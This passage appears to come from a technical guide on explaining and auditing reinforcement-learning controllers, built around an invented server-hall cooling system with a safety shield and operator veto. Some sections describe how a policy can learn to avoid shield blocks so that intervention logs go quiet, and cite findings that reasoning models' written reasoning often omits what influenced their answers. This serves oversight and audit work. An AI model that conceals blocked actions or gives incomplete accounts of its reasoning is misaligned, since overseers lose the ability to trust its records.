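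| Shield and safety model | The estimated chance that the load keeps rising falls from 20% to 10% | "Lower" appears to have had a risk of 0.045, within the limit |
| Authority settings | The temperature limit returns to 28 °C | "Lower" appears to have had a risk of 0.02 |
| Input processing | The filter averages ten minutes instead of five | The policy appears to have received a different temperature |

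### Replaying a decision on the stored versions

The owner can still explain a past decision after the policy changes by replaying it with the old file versions and the old inputs. Logs can identify each version by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one number in the file changes. A hash can confirm that a file is the right version, but it can't be used to rebuild the file, so the owner must also keep the file.

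1. Before a new version of any part goes live, save the file and its hash in an archive that nobody can edit.
2. At each decision, log the hashes of all five parts, the inputs that the policy and the shield received, and the random seed. For a policy with a memory, log the memory values too.
3. To explain a past decision, load the versions with those hashes and run the policy on its inputs. Check the proposal and the action values against the log.
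4. Run the shield on its own inputs and check the risks and the permitted actions.
5. Apply the authority settings to the operator's logged response, since nobody can replay a person, and check the executed action.
6. Compute the explanation if everything matches. If not, report the first step at which the replay and the log differ.

The seed is the number software starts from when it generates random choices. If a policy proposes "lower" with a probability of 60%, a replay without the seed will propose something else about four times in ten. Even with the seed, another processor may round numbers slightly differently, which could reverse a near tie between actions. An investigator can use the action values in the log to see whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from the wrong version.

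A policy that learns online may change after every decision. Storing every version is feasible for a small network. One with 100,000 parameters takes about 0.4 MB, and the constructed controller makes 288 decisions a day, so a year of versions would need about 42 GB. For a much larger network, the owner could save one version a day and reconstruct the rest from the logged training data, but that requires repeating every update exactly. It is simpler to let the controller learn in the background and release a new policy once a day.

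The archive has to last as long as the logs that refer to it. If a deployer keeps its logs for the six months required by the AI Act but deletes old policies after one month, five months of logs will contain hashes of policies that no longer exist in the archive.

### Storing explanations or recomputing them

The owner could avoid replay by computing an explanation at every decision and storing it. The explanation would then use the right versions, and nobody could adjust it after an incident to make it look better. However, the owner has to predict what people will ask. An explanation of why the policy preferred "lower" to "hold" doesn't help someone who later asks why it didn't raise the cooling. Some methods are also too slow. The original RACCER search for counterfactuals would take most of each five-minute step.

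Recomputing an explanation later lets reviewers ask any question about a decision, including with methods that didn't exist when it was made. But this requires a complete archive, and an error in the explanation tool could produce a wrong answer even when the replay is perfect.

The best arrangement for the constructed controller is to store the nine component values and three risks at decision time and recompute everything else. These are only 12 numbers per decision, and they are enough to answer most contrastive questions about 14:00. They also provide the check in steps 3 and 4. An explanation computed later should include the version of the policy it describes and the version of the tool that produced it.

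### Describing what changed between two versions

A manager may also want to know how the new policy differs from the old one. Finding the states in which the two versions choose different actions is more informative than comparing the networks' parameters, because thousands of parameters can change without affecting a single decision.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS for comparing two policies in this way:

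1. One policy controls a simulator, and the software checks at every step what the other would have done.
2. When their choices differ, the software saves the state and lets the second policy take over for a fixed number of steps.
3. It then returns to the saved state and continues with the first policy.
4. The policies swap roles and the process repeats, because the policy in control determines which situations arise.
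5. The software ranks the disagreements and shows the most important ones as short video clips, with both policies on screen together.

The importance of a disagreement depends on where each policy ends up:

importance = | V(last state under policy 1) − V(last state under policy 2) |

V adds the two policies' estimates of how good a state is, after the software rescales each policy's estimates to run from 0 to 1. Two cars that overtake on different sides and then return to the same position get a score of zero, even if each policy estimates a much lower value for the other's choice than for its own.

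In the first of two studies, 74 people tried to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Some saw disagreement clips and others saw separate highlights of each agent. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs of agents. In the highlights group, some people thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

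The second study provides weaker evidence. In it, 45 people judged which of two simulated drivers more strongly showed a trait such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips gave significantly better results for one pair of drivers, but Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to an unrepresentative set of highlights. Neither study found a significant difference in people's confidence or satisfaction.

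These studies compared separately trained agents, so their results may not carry over to two versions of the same policy, which could differ in subtler ways. The method also needs a simulator and action values. Its importance score leaves out what happens before the last state, so it could miss a hall that briefly overheats and then recovers. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure to collect the states that each policy reaches after a disagreement. For the server hall, comparing those states might show that the new version tends to keep the air cooler and use more electricity.

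For a system with a shield, the comparison should use proposed actions. Both versions of the constructed controller execute "hold" at 14:00, so comparing executed actions would show no change. If the simulator includes the shield, both versions hold the cooling and the disagreement may get a score of zero. If it doesn't, the old version lowers the cooling and the clip shows an energy saving that the real hall would not have had. A summary of the new version should include this disagreement even if its score is zero, because it changes what the intervention log records.

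### When the intervention log goes quiet

An intervention penalty is a negative reward the policy receives when it proposes an action that the shield blocks. In the constructed example, the penalty reduces the value of "lower" by 2 points, and the other components stay the same.

| Action | Energy | Temperature | Wear | Intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | −20 | −9 | −3 | −2 | −34 |
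| Hold | −26 | −6 | −1 | 0 | −33 |
| Raise | −34 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −39 |

With the same readings as at 14:00, the policy now proposes "hold". The shield permits it and logs no intervention. The hall is no safer, because the executed action is the same and "lower" would still have a risk of 0.08. Any penalty above 1 point would have changed the proposal, since "lower" was only 1 point ahead.

However, the reasons for holding the cooling have changed. Compared with "lower", "hold" now has advantages of 3 points for temperature, 2 for wear and 2 for avoiding an intervention, and a disadvantage of 6 for energy. All three advantages are needed to outweigh the energy disadvantage. An explanation that mentions only the cooler hall and the reduced wear would therefore be misleading, because "hold" had the same two advantages under the old policy, which still proposed "lower".

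The new policy has also learned to avoid a particular block, which is different from learning to avoid heat. If the operator restored the 28 °C limit, the shield would permit "lower", but the policy may keep proposing "hold" until it learns that the penalty no longer applies. The log would show no interventions or other sign that the old safety limit was still increasing energy use.

A manager who sees fewer interventions might conclude that the hall has become safer. That is one possibility among several:

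| Cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Conditions became milder | Run the old policy and the old shield on the new readings. They produce fewer blocks too |
| The policy learned to avoid blocked actions | Run both policies on the same old readings. The new one proposes fewer actions that the old shield blocks |
| Someone relaxed the shield, or its model changed | Check the new proposals with the old shield. It blocks more of them |
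| A mask now removes actions before the policy chooses | Compare the policy's choices with and without the mask |
| The shield or its log failed | Replay the logged inputs through the stored shield and look for missing blocks |
| The controller made fewer decisions | Count blocks per 1,000 decisions |

Several causes can operate at once, and swapping one part at a time gives a rough estimate of each one's effect. Suppose the constructed controller had 120 blocks per 1,000 decisions in June and 30 in August. Running June's policy and shield on August's readings produces 100 blocks, so milder conditions account for a reduction of 20. Switching to August's policy lowers the number to 40, a reduction of 60, and then switching to August's shield lowers it to 30, a reduction of 10. Swapping the parts in a different order could give somewhat different figures. August's readings also depend partly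 on what August's policy did earlier, so the policy may have caused some of the milder conditions.

Logging the risk of every action at every step, even when the shield blocks nothing, can make a period with few or no blocked proposals easier to interpret. The owner can then count critical states, in which only some actions are safe, separately from blocked proposals. The 14:00 state is critical with either policy. If blocked proposals fall while the number of critical states stays the same, the policy is still reaching dangerous states but proposing fewer unsafe actions in them.

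### Removing a shield after training

An owner may be tempted to switch the shield off after a long period without interventions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues tested the effect of removing a shield that agents had trained with. They used six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit without colliding with a moving robot, in which the agent could observe only part of its situation. Some agents had no shield, some kept theirs throughout, and others had one for the first 1,000 episodes (complete runs of the task), after which the researchers removed it suddenly or gradually.

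The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks. Carr and colleagues report the counts across 5,000 episodes for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was removed suddenly committed about half as many violations as agents that never had one, which is still far from safe. The shield had masked forbidden actions, so the agents had never taken one or received the negative reward that followed. They had little reason to avoid those actions once they became available. With gradual removal, the probability that the shield applied fell slowly from 1 to 0. Agents occasionally took an unsafe action and learned from the result while the shield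 still prevented most of the others.

Even removing the shield gradually did not eliminate violations, and the agents learned partly by causing them. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulator but not in a working server hall. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too conservative, for instance when the states it prevents are unfortunate but not safety-critical. The averages also don't show how results differed between tasks. In one task, the shield often restricted nothing, and the actions it did block would rarely have caused a collision.

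An owner who watched only the rewards could easily miss the problem, because agents trained with a shield kept performing well after losing it. In the constructed example, removing the shield would also remove the intervention penalty. If the policy kept learning, the value of "lower" could return to −32, and the controller would then carry out an action with an 8% risk of exceeding 27 °C.

### Planning changes before approval

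Medical device regulation offers one way to control changes to a learned system after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally get a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Developers who regularly retrain a model could therefore have to apply repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes as part of the original application.

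FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the impact assessment should consider the changes both individually and cumulatively. The plan can cover automatic and manual updates, and updates that differ between hospitals or patients, but the device must keep its intended use. Changes outside the plan still need a new application.

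In the previous version of this guidance, which is more detailed, FDA asks manufacturers to link every planned change to a specific performance test and to state how often they expect to make updates, which could range from once a year to continuously. For automatic updates, FDA suggests limiting how far the device may change. Manufacturers should tell users about changes, for example through new instructions or a version history. The guidance is non-binding, but a manufacturer can break the law by departing from an authorized plan.

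FDA's rules don't apply to a cooling controller, but its owner could borrow the format. A plan for the intervention penalty might look like this:

- **Change:** add a penalty of up to 2 points for each blocked proposal.
- **Test:** replay a year of stored states on both versions, and reject the new one if it proposes more actions over the risk limit or uses over 3% more energy.
- **Impact:** the operator gets fewer alerts, but the number of blocks stops being a usable measure of danger, so the monthly report must count critical states instead.

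Cumulative effects need a separate test. If each update is allowed to raise the average inlet temperature by up to 0.1 °C, ten updates could each pass and together raise it by 1 °C. Comparing every new version with the originally approved one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the total increase.

Regulators are still working out how to regulate systems that change more freely. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which may continue to adjust after deployment. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy. If updates differ between sites, two hospitals could use the same product and give the same patient different results. Explaining either result would require the identifier of the local version that produced it, not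 just a general version history.

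## Choosing which decisions to explain and assembling the record

The constructed controller makes 288 decisions a day. Software can record each one, but nobody will read them all, so the owner needs a rule for choosing which to show. Most published rules score each decision using the policy's own estimates or its history. These scores help people judge a policy, but they can miss a blocked action or a failed sensor.

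### Where the choice mattered most

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarise an agent's behaviour with short clips of its most important states. A state is important if the best action is worth much more than the worst:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

At 14:00 the best action was "lower", at −32, and the worst was "raise", at −39, so the importance was 7. The algorithm builds a summary as follows:

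1. Run the agent in a simulator and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Add the state to the summary if there is room. Otherwise, add it only if it is more important than the least important state there, and remove that one.
3. Save the steps just before and after the state, so that viewers can follow what happened.
4. Wait a fixed number of steps before considering another state, so that the clips don't overlap.

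A summary made this way could be five clips of the same hot afternoon. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps whichever is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for different lengths of time. In the first experiment, 40 people chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. They picked the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of a game, which made the best agent look reckless. HIGHLIGHTS also beat randomly chosen clips overall, but the difference was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS for the hardest pair. People's confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy, possibly because they couldn't tell what a short summary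 had left out.

The method is still used. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study, and Gajcin and colleagues adapted its importance measure to choose their 100 bike-sharing states.

The score can mislead because it depends on the worst action, even if no sensible controller would take it. If the constructed controller could also switch the cooling off, an action valued at −200, the importance at 14:00 would jump from 7 to 168 without making the real choice any harder. The score also relies on the agent's own action values, so a badly trained agent may give low scores to states that people would consider important. Amitai and Amir add that agents of very different quality can produce similar summaries if they behave alike in the most important states.

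### Common, rare and difficult moments

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select moments for several reasons besides importance.

| Dimension | What it selects | Possible example in a server hall |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | States the agent visits often or rarely | A mild night, or a chiller failure |
| Execution certainty | States in which the agent nearly always takes the same action, or varies it | A load level at which it alternates between "lower" and "hold" |
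| Transition value | States at least as good, or at least as bad, as every state that could follow | The hottest point of a warm spell |
| Sequence | A likely path from a bad state to a good one | Recovery after the hall overheats |

They measure certainty by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over N possible actions:

evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

The result is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all available actions equally often. A policy that chose "lower" 60% of the time, "hold" 30% and "raise" 10% in a given state would score 0.82, meaning it is quite uncertain there.

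Sequeira and Gervasio created three agents for the game Frogger. One played well, one reacted to cars that were too far away, and one had such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never got across. The researchers analysed the answers of 77 people who watched clips chosen in 11 ways.

No selection method gave people an accurate picture of every agent. Clips of only favourable or only difficult moments misled them, while a mixture of frequent and infrequent situations worked well overall. People who saw a summary with one clip of every type were the least confident and often wrong, perhaps because it was too varied to follow. People also thought the third agent needed practice everywhere, although its main problem was the river.

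A report containing only the five hottest moments of the month could make a good cooling controller look unreliable. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding overall performance figures and a short description of what each clip represents. In the server hall, the description might be "one of 35 blocked proposals among today's 288 decisions".

### XRL-DINE and conflicts between rewards

Reward decomposition explains a decision, and interestingness elements identify which decisions deserve an explanation, but neither does both. Feit and colleagues combine them in XRL-DINE. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) similarly combines decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS. In XRL-DINE, each reward component, or "reward channel", has its own action values, and the software uses these values to produce three types of element.

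An "Important Interaction" is a decision in which at least one channel gives the actions very unequal values and would have selected a different action on its own. The threshold ρ sets how unequal the values must be. At 14:00 the temperature values alone favoured "raise" and the wear values alone favoured "hold", so with a low enough ρ, XRL-DINE would mark the proposal of "lower" as an Important Interaction. Feit and colleagues use the inequality of action values instead of Sequeira and Gervasio's measure of certainty, which is uninformative for a value-based policy that has finished learning because such a policy always takes the same action in a given state.

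A "Reward Channel Extremum" is a state that is either better than every possible next state or worse than all of them, overall or for one reward channel. The threshold φ sets the minimum difference. To find these states, the software has to predict what would follow each action. Feit and colleagues train an additional neural network on the system's stored experience to make these predictions, so errors in that network can produce false extrema.

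"Reward Channel Dominance" shows how much each channel contributes to the value of each action, in the absolute and relative forms described earlier.

The dashboard places the readings, the rewards, the chosen actions and the important interactions on a shared timeline. Colours identify the channels, and column charts show the dominance values. When a developer points at one item, the dashboard highlights everything else from the same time step. It rescales the readings to fit on one graph. This makes trends easy to compare but hides the actual temperature in degrees, so an operator would also need the original values.

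Feit and colleagues tested XRL-DINE on SWIM, a simulated web application. The system can add or remove servers, or adjust a "dimmer" that controls how many requests receive optional content such as recommendations. The reward had channels for user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, weighted 4, 2 and 1.

In one example, requests increased and the system turned the dimmer down, although the revenue channel repeatedly favoured more servers. At one step the system made no change. The dominance chart showed that user satisfaction mattered most in that decision but wasn't enough to settle it alone. The small contribution from running costs was also needed to rule out adding a server. A developer who would rather pay for more servers could see from this which weights to reconsider.

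Over 62,000 time steps, changing ρ moved the share of decisions marked as important from nearly zero to 100%. Developers can therefore control how much they have to read, but the test doesn't show which setting selects the most useful decisions. Feit and colleagues tested only one system and measured mental effort only indirectly, by counting elements, although Metzger and colleagues later ran a user study.

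XRL-DINE works only with value-based learning, because policy-based systems lack the action values it needs. Delayed effects can also make its output hard to interpret. A new server takes time to start, for example, while turning the dimmer down helps immediately.

In the SWIM test, Feit and colleagues also added a fixed penalty to every channel for illegal actions. If the cooling controller's developers did the same for blocked proposals, the penalty would be spread across energy, temperature and wear. Recording it in a separate intervention component avoids this confusion.

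### What to keep whatever the score

The 14:00 decision could easily be left off a list of the day's most important decisions. Its importance score was only 7, and the policy estimated a loss of only 1 point from the shield's block. But a manager or investigator may well ask why the executed action differed from the proposed one. None of these scores uses the shield's risk estimates. The operator's change at 09:00 would have no score, because the policy made no decision then.

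Missing evidence can distort the importance score. Suppose the inlet sensor sticks at 22 °C while the hall heats up. The policy could rate all three actions almost equally, so the software would calculate a low score just when somebody needs to check the hall.

The owner should therefore always keep three kinds of event available for review, regardless of score:

- every safety intervention, including changes that a mask or filter makes;
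- every operator action, including changes to settings and responses that arrive too late;
- every decision with missing, stale or substituted evidence, or with a gap in the record.

At 120 blocks per 1,000 decisions, the constructed controller would have about 35 blocks a day, which could bring back the overload that selection was meant to prevent. The display can limit this by grouping similar blocks. Twelve blocks in an hour with the same rule and similar readings can take up one line, with a count and links to the separate records. The software should start a new group if the temperature limit, the shield version or the operator's response changes.

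After these events, the remaining space can go to a few high-scoring decisions and a few chosen at random. The random ones show readers ordinary behaviour and may reveal problems that the score misses. Each entry should state why the software selected it, so that readers don't mistake a list of unusual events for a typical day. Selection should affect only what people see first, and the software should still store all 288 records.

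### One record for the cooling decision

The complete record for 14:00 combines the four parts and lists the version of everything that could change. The version numbers here are all invented, but in a real record each would point to an archived file and its hash.

| Part | Contents | Version |
|---|---|---|
| State evidence | Inlet air 25.4 °C, measured at 13:59:50, accurate to within 0.5 °C. Load 820 kW and rising, last measured at 13:59:55. No inputs missing | Input processing 5 |
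| Reward components (energy, temperature, wear) | "Lower": −20, −9, −3. "Hold": −26, −6, −1. "Raise": −34, −2, −3. The policy proposed "lower" | Policy 412; reward weights 7 |
| Safety intervention | Risk of passing 27 °C within 30 minutes: "lower" 0.08, "hold" 0.03, "raise" 0.01. Limit 0.05. The shield blocked "lower", and the controller selected the permitted action with the highest value, "hold" | Shield and safety model 19 |
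| Operator authority | The shift operator cut the temperature limit from 28 to 27 °C at 09:00. She could veto "hold" for 60 seconds after 14:00:00, which would have left "raise". No response. Display time of the alert not logged. Only the site engineer could disable the shield, with a second signature | Authority settings 33 |
| Result | The controller executed "hold" by default at 14:01:00 and credited the later reward to "hold" | Controller software 8 |
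| Calculated afterwards | Contributions to the 1-point margin: inlet reading +2.5, load reading −1.5. With the limit at 28 °C, "lower" would have had a risk of 0.02 | Explanation tool 2 |

The last row is separate because it contains a tool's results, which a later version of the tool could correct. The logged entries above it should never change. The missing display time needs an explicit entry because a blank field could mean that nobody checked.

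### Three versions of the explanation

The operator needs a message at 14:00, while she can still act:

> Cooling will stay at its current level because lowering it has an estimated 8% risk of taking the inlet air above 27 °C within 30 minutes, and the risk limit is 5%. You can veto this decision until 14:01. A veto would raise the cooling.

The message gives a clock time because "you have 60 seconds" would be false if the alert appeared late. It also describes what a veto would do.

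An investigator needs a fuller account:

> At 14:00, policy 412 received an inlet temperature of 25.4 °C and a load of 820 kW and rising. It proposed lowering the cooling, which it rated 1 point above holding because an expected energy advantage of 6 points outweighed disadvantages of 3 for temperature and 2 for wear. Shield 19 estimated an 8% risk that lowering the cooling would take the inlet air past 27 °C within 30 minutes. This exceeded the 5% limit, so the shield blocked the action, and the controller selected "hold", the permitted action with the highest value. The shift operator had lowered the temperature limit from 28 °C to 27 °C at 09:00, as her role allowed. Under the old limit, the estimated risk would have been 2% and the shield would have permitted "lower". The controller sent an alert at 14:00:00 and accepted vetoes for 60 seconds. It received no response, so by default it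 kept the cooling at its current level. The log does not record when the alert appeared on the operator's screen or whether she saw it.

A developer can start with the values and the checks they suggest:

| Debugging item | Value at 14:00 | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Lower" minus "hold" | Energy +6, temperature −3, wear −2 | Whether the energy weight is justified, since cutting it by more than a sixth reverses the choice |
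| Contributions of the readings | Inlet +2.5, load −1.5 | Whether the proposal changes between 24.9 and 25.9 °C |
| Action credited with the reward | "Hold" | Whether it matches the executed action |
| Versions | Policy 412, reward weights 7, shield 19, input processing 5 | Whether a replay produces the logged values |

All three readers get the same facts about the block, in different amounts of detail. Compare this with a bad version:

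> At 14:00 the controller decided to hold the cooling to save energy, and the operator approved.

"Decided to hold" omits the policy's proposal to lower the cooling. "To save energy" gets the main trade-off backwards, because the policy's estimate for "hold" was 6 points worse on energy than for "lower". "The operator approved" treats the operator's silence as consent, although she may never have seen the alert. The sentence also leaves out the safety rule that changed the action from "lower" to "hold", and the operator's 09:00 decision that made the rule stricter.

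The energy claim is an easy mistake to make because "hold" scores 8 points better on energy than "raise", so a tool that compared only the permitted actions could produce the claim. If a manager believed it and cut the energy weight, the shield would still block "lower" whenever the policy proposed it in the same conditions.

### Text from a language model

Language models can turn a record into readable answers and help people who don't know which explanation method to ask for. The research institute paluno (2023) describes Chat4XAI, a chatbot built on a language model, as a way for developers and users to discuss a system's decisions with it. The institute's paper, *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023), names debugging and legal compliance among the reasons for understanding such decisions.

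TalkToAgent, by Kim and colleagues, matches each question to a suitable method. For "which reading mattered most?", it estimates Shapley values. For "what is the policy trying to achieve?", it splits the expected reward by component and over time. For "what if?", it simulates an alternative and compares the results. Users can specify different actions, propose a simple rule-based controller, or ask for behaviour that is, for example, "more conservative". For the last of these, the software smooths the policy's actions:

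new action = previous new action + α × (policy's action − previous new action)

If a fan was running at 50% and the policy chose 60%, an α of 0.3 would give a simulated speed of 53%. A language model chooses α from the user's wording, so the answer should state the value chosen.

TalkToAgent's evaluator checks generated code, but Kim and colleagues describe no similar check on the explainer's prose, which they assess through examples. They warn that the wording can vary between runs with the same settings, even though the underlying calculations are reproducible. After they corrected an error in their Shapley software, the new results differed slightly from those in an earlier figure, and a reader who had only the text could not have noticed the error.

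The owner of the server hall can check generated text against the record before anyone sees it:

1. Split the text into single claims, and require the language model to name the record field that supports each one.
2. Use ordinary software to compare every number, time, action and role with that field.
3. Recalculate every comparison. "Hold saves energy" fails against "lower", because −26 is worse than −20.
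4. Check each stated cause against a list of permitted links. Reward components can explain the proposal, while a change from "lower" to "hold" has to cite the shield.
5. Check for omissions. Any account of an executed action must include interventions, the operator's actual response and missing evidence that could affect the answer.
6. If a claim fails, remove it or use a fixed template, then check the whole text again.

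A second language model can help find unsupported claims, but it may make the same mistake as the first, so it shouldn't be the final check. For the operator's two sentences, a template filled from the record is safer and faster than generated text.

A language model that explains the cooling policy can't remember making the decision, because a different system made it. If someone asks it "why did you hold the cooling?" without giving it the record, it can only produce a plausible story. The problem is less obvious when a language model chooses the actions itself and writes out its reasoning first. That text may be useful evidence, but it can leave out what influenced the choice.

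In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions that contained hints to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models may have different rates, but an owner can't assume that their accounts are complete. Even an honest account of the model's reasoning wouldn't establish whether the shield later blocked the action or when an alert reached the operator's screen, so those facts have to come from the shield and console logs.

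## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

Comparing an explanation with the decision record shows only whether the two agree. If the record overstates how much the policy used a reading, an explanation that matches the record will repeat the error. A fidelity test therefore compares each claim with the system that made the decision. This test needs no human participants, but testing whether the explanation helps people does.

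### Changing the cited evidence

If a reading influenced the proposal, changing it should change the policy's preferences. Cheng and colleagues describe a common test in which researchers remove the inputs or states that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. When two explanation methods identify the same number of inputs, the method whose inputs lower performance more when removed has the higher fidelity. Removing supposedly unimportant inputs should make little difference. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a version that removes features one at a time, in order of importance or in reverse, and checks whether the output changes in line with the ranking.

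For the 14:00 decision in the constructed example, the margin between "lower" and "hold" is a better measure than performance. The two actions were only 1 point apart, so even a reversed choice would hardly change the total reward, and the shield would have blocked "lower" anyway. The stored Shapley calculation gives definite predictions for the margin:

- With a typical inlet reading instead of 25.4 °C, it should fall from +1 to about −1, so the policy should no longer prefer "lower" to "hold".
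- With a typical load instead of 820 kW and rising, it should rise to about +3.

The predicted margins are averages over many situations, so the developer should try several replacement values from the hall's history. But if the test fills in those values exactly as the Shapley tool did, it repeats the tool's calculation and can reveal only coding errors. Changing the simulated hall itself is a stronger test, for the same reason that Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks in Breakout instead of blurring the picture.

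Explanations of the whole policy need a different test. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) compares written rules with the actions in replayed decisions. It also counts the states that no rule covers and the conditions that appear under more than one action. Accuracy alone can mislead. If the cooling policy proposes "hold" in 80% of states, the rule "always hold" is 80% accurate but misses every proposal to lower or raise the cooling. Its recall for each of those two actions, the share of that action's cases it identifies, is zero.

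A single score for the whole explanation could hide a weak part in the same way. Shefin and colleagues avoid this by scoring their graphs separately on the action, the policy in charge, the estimated risk and the estimated reward.

### Comparing component values with later rewards

The component values for "lower" at 14:00 add up to its action value of −32, but that doesn't show whether the predictions are right. To check them, the developer can start a simulator from the recorded state, take "lower", follow the policy and add up the discounted penalties for each component. If the predictions are right, the averages over many runs should be close to the stored values.

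The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If the temperature penalty has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, the average of 400 runs has a standard error of 0.3, which is precise enough to distinguish −9 for "lower" from −6 for "hold". Using the same random changes in load for both actions usually makes the comparison more precise.

The simulation also has to match the assumptions behind the values. If the values assume that the shield stays on after the first action, the simulated shield must stay on too. Measurements from the real hall can check only the prediction for "hold", because that was the action executed.

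Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found an error that only comparing an agent's predictions with its behavior would reveal. They trained an agent to play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas on a map. Its component values predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for many actions that attacked enemies. Yet the agent seemed to attack friendly objects only when it had no other option.

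The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its estimates included the random attacks from training. The components still added up to the total because the software calculated the total by adding them.

### Replaying interventions without the shield

The record attributes the change from "lower" to "hold" to the shield. A developer can test this in simulation:

1. Replay the stored decision with the shield on, and check that it produces "hold".
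2. Repeat the decision with the shield off. The executed action should now be "lower". If it is still "hold", something else caused or could have caused the change.
3. Force "lower" in the simulator many times and count how often the inlet air passes 27 °C.
4. Repeat the first two steps for decisions with no logged intervention. The action should stay the same, and any difference points to an intervention that the log missed.

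In the third step, the simulator has to take the safest actions after "lower", because the shield's 8% estimate assumes them. The number of violations will still vary by chance. If the true risk is 8%, 1,000 runs will produce between 63 and 97 violations about 95% of the time.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) use a similar replay to show people an action the agent did not take. Their software, COViz, forces a simulated car to take its second-best action, lets the policy drive for a few more steps, and then returns to the saved state. When they selected states by the gap between action values, the car tended to return to its original path immediately, so the videos of the actual and forced actions looked almost identical.

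The cooling controller could produce the same result. If it lowered the cooling for five minutes and then raised it again, the hall might look as if the block had made no difference. That would not show what happens if the controller keeps the cooling low for half an hour. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

### Testing authority in a drill

The written rules, software permissions and console controls can be inconsistent. In a drill, people in each role try both the permitted and the prohibited actions listed for them in the record. They should use their normal accounts on a test copy of the control system.

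| Attempt in the constructed example | Result the record implies |
|---|---|
| The shift operator vetoes "hold" after 20 seconds | The controller raises the cooling |
| She vetoes it after 70 seconds | The controller keeps "hold" and logs a late response |
| She cuts the temperature limit | The shield uses the new limit at the next decision |
| She tries to disable the shield | The system refuses |
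| The site engineer tries to disable it alone | The system refuses |
| The site engineer tries again with a second signature | The shield switches off, and the log stores both names |

If the system refuses an operator's veto, the record overstates the operator's authority. It is just as serious if an account can still disable the shield because somebody forgot to remove an old permission, since an investigator relying on the record would rule out the account's holder.

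A planned drill tests the permissions but gives little evidence of whether an operator would notice the alert. To test this, the owner can send a harmless test alert during an ordinary shift and measure when it appears on the screen and when the operator responds.

### What a pass does not prove

An explanation can faithfully describe a bad decision, so *Evaluating Explainability* treats the explanation's fidelity and the model's accuracy as independent. Each test misses particular faults.

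| Passed test | Fault that may remain |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The sensor was wrong, or the policy uses other readings in states that nobody tested |
| Components | The reward measures the wrong thing, or the simulator behaves unlike the hall |
| Shield replay | The safety limit is too strict or too loose, or the simulator omits a hazard |
| Authority drill | The operator misses the real alert on a busy night |

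The number of tested decisions also matters. If 60 randomly chosen decisions all pass, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, or about 14 of the controller's 288 daily decisions. Blocks and operator actions need their own samples because a random selection will contain few of them.

Fidelity tests do not show whether a person understands the explanation. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding reveal only users' opinions.

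### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues tested explanations of their game agent on 124 people from Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with bars for the reward components, and a fourth saw the game with both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

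Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had not. The difference for saliency maps was just short of significance.

The explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Only eight participants noticed the false penalties for damaging friendly forts, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is encouraging for developers, but most people who saw the bars still missed the error.

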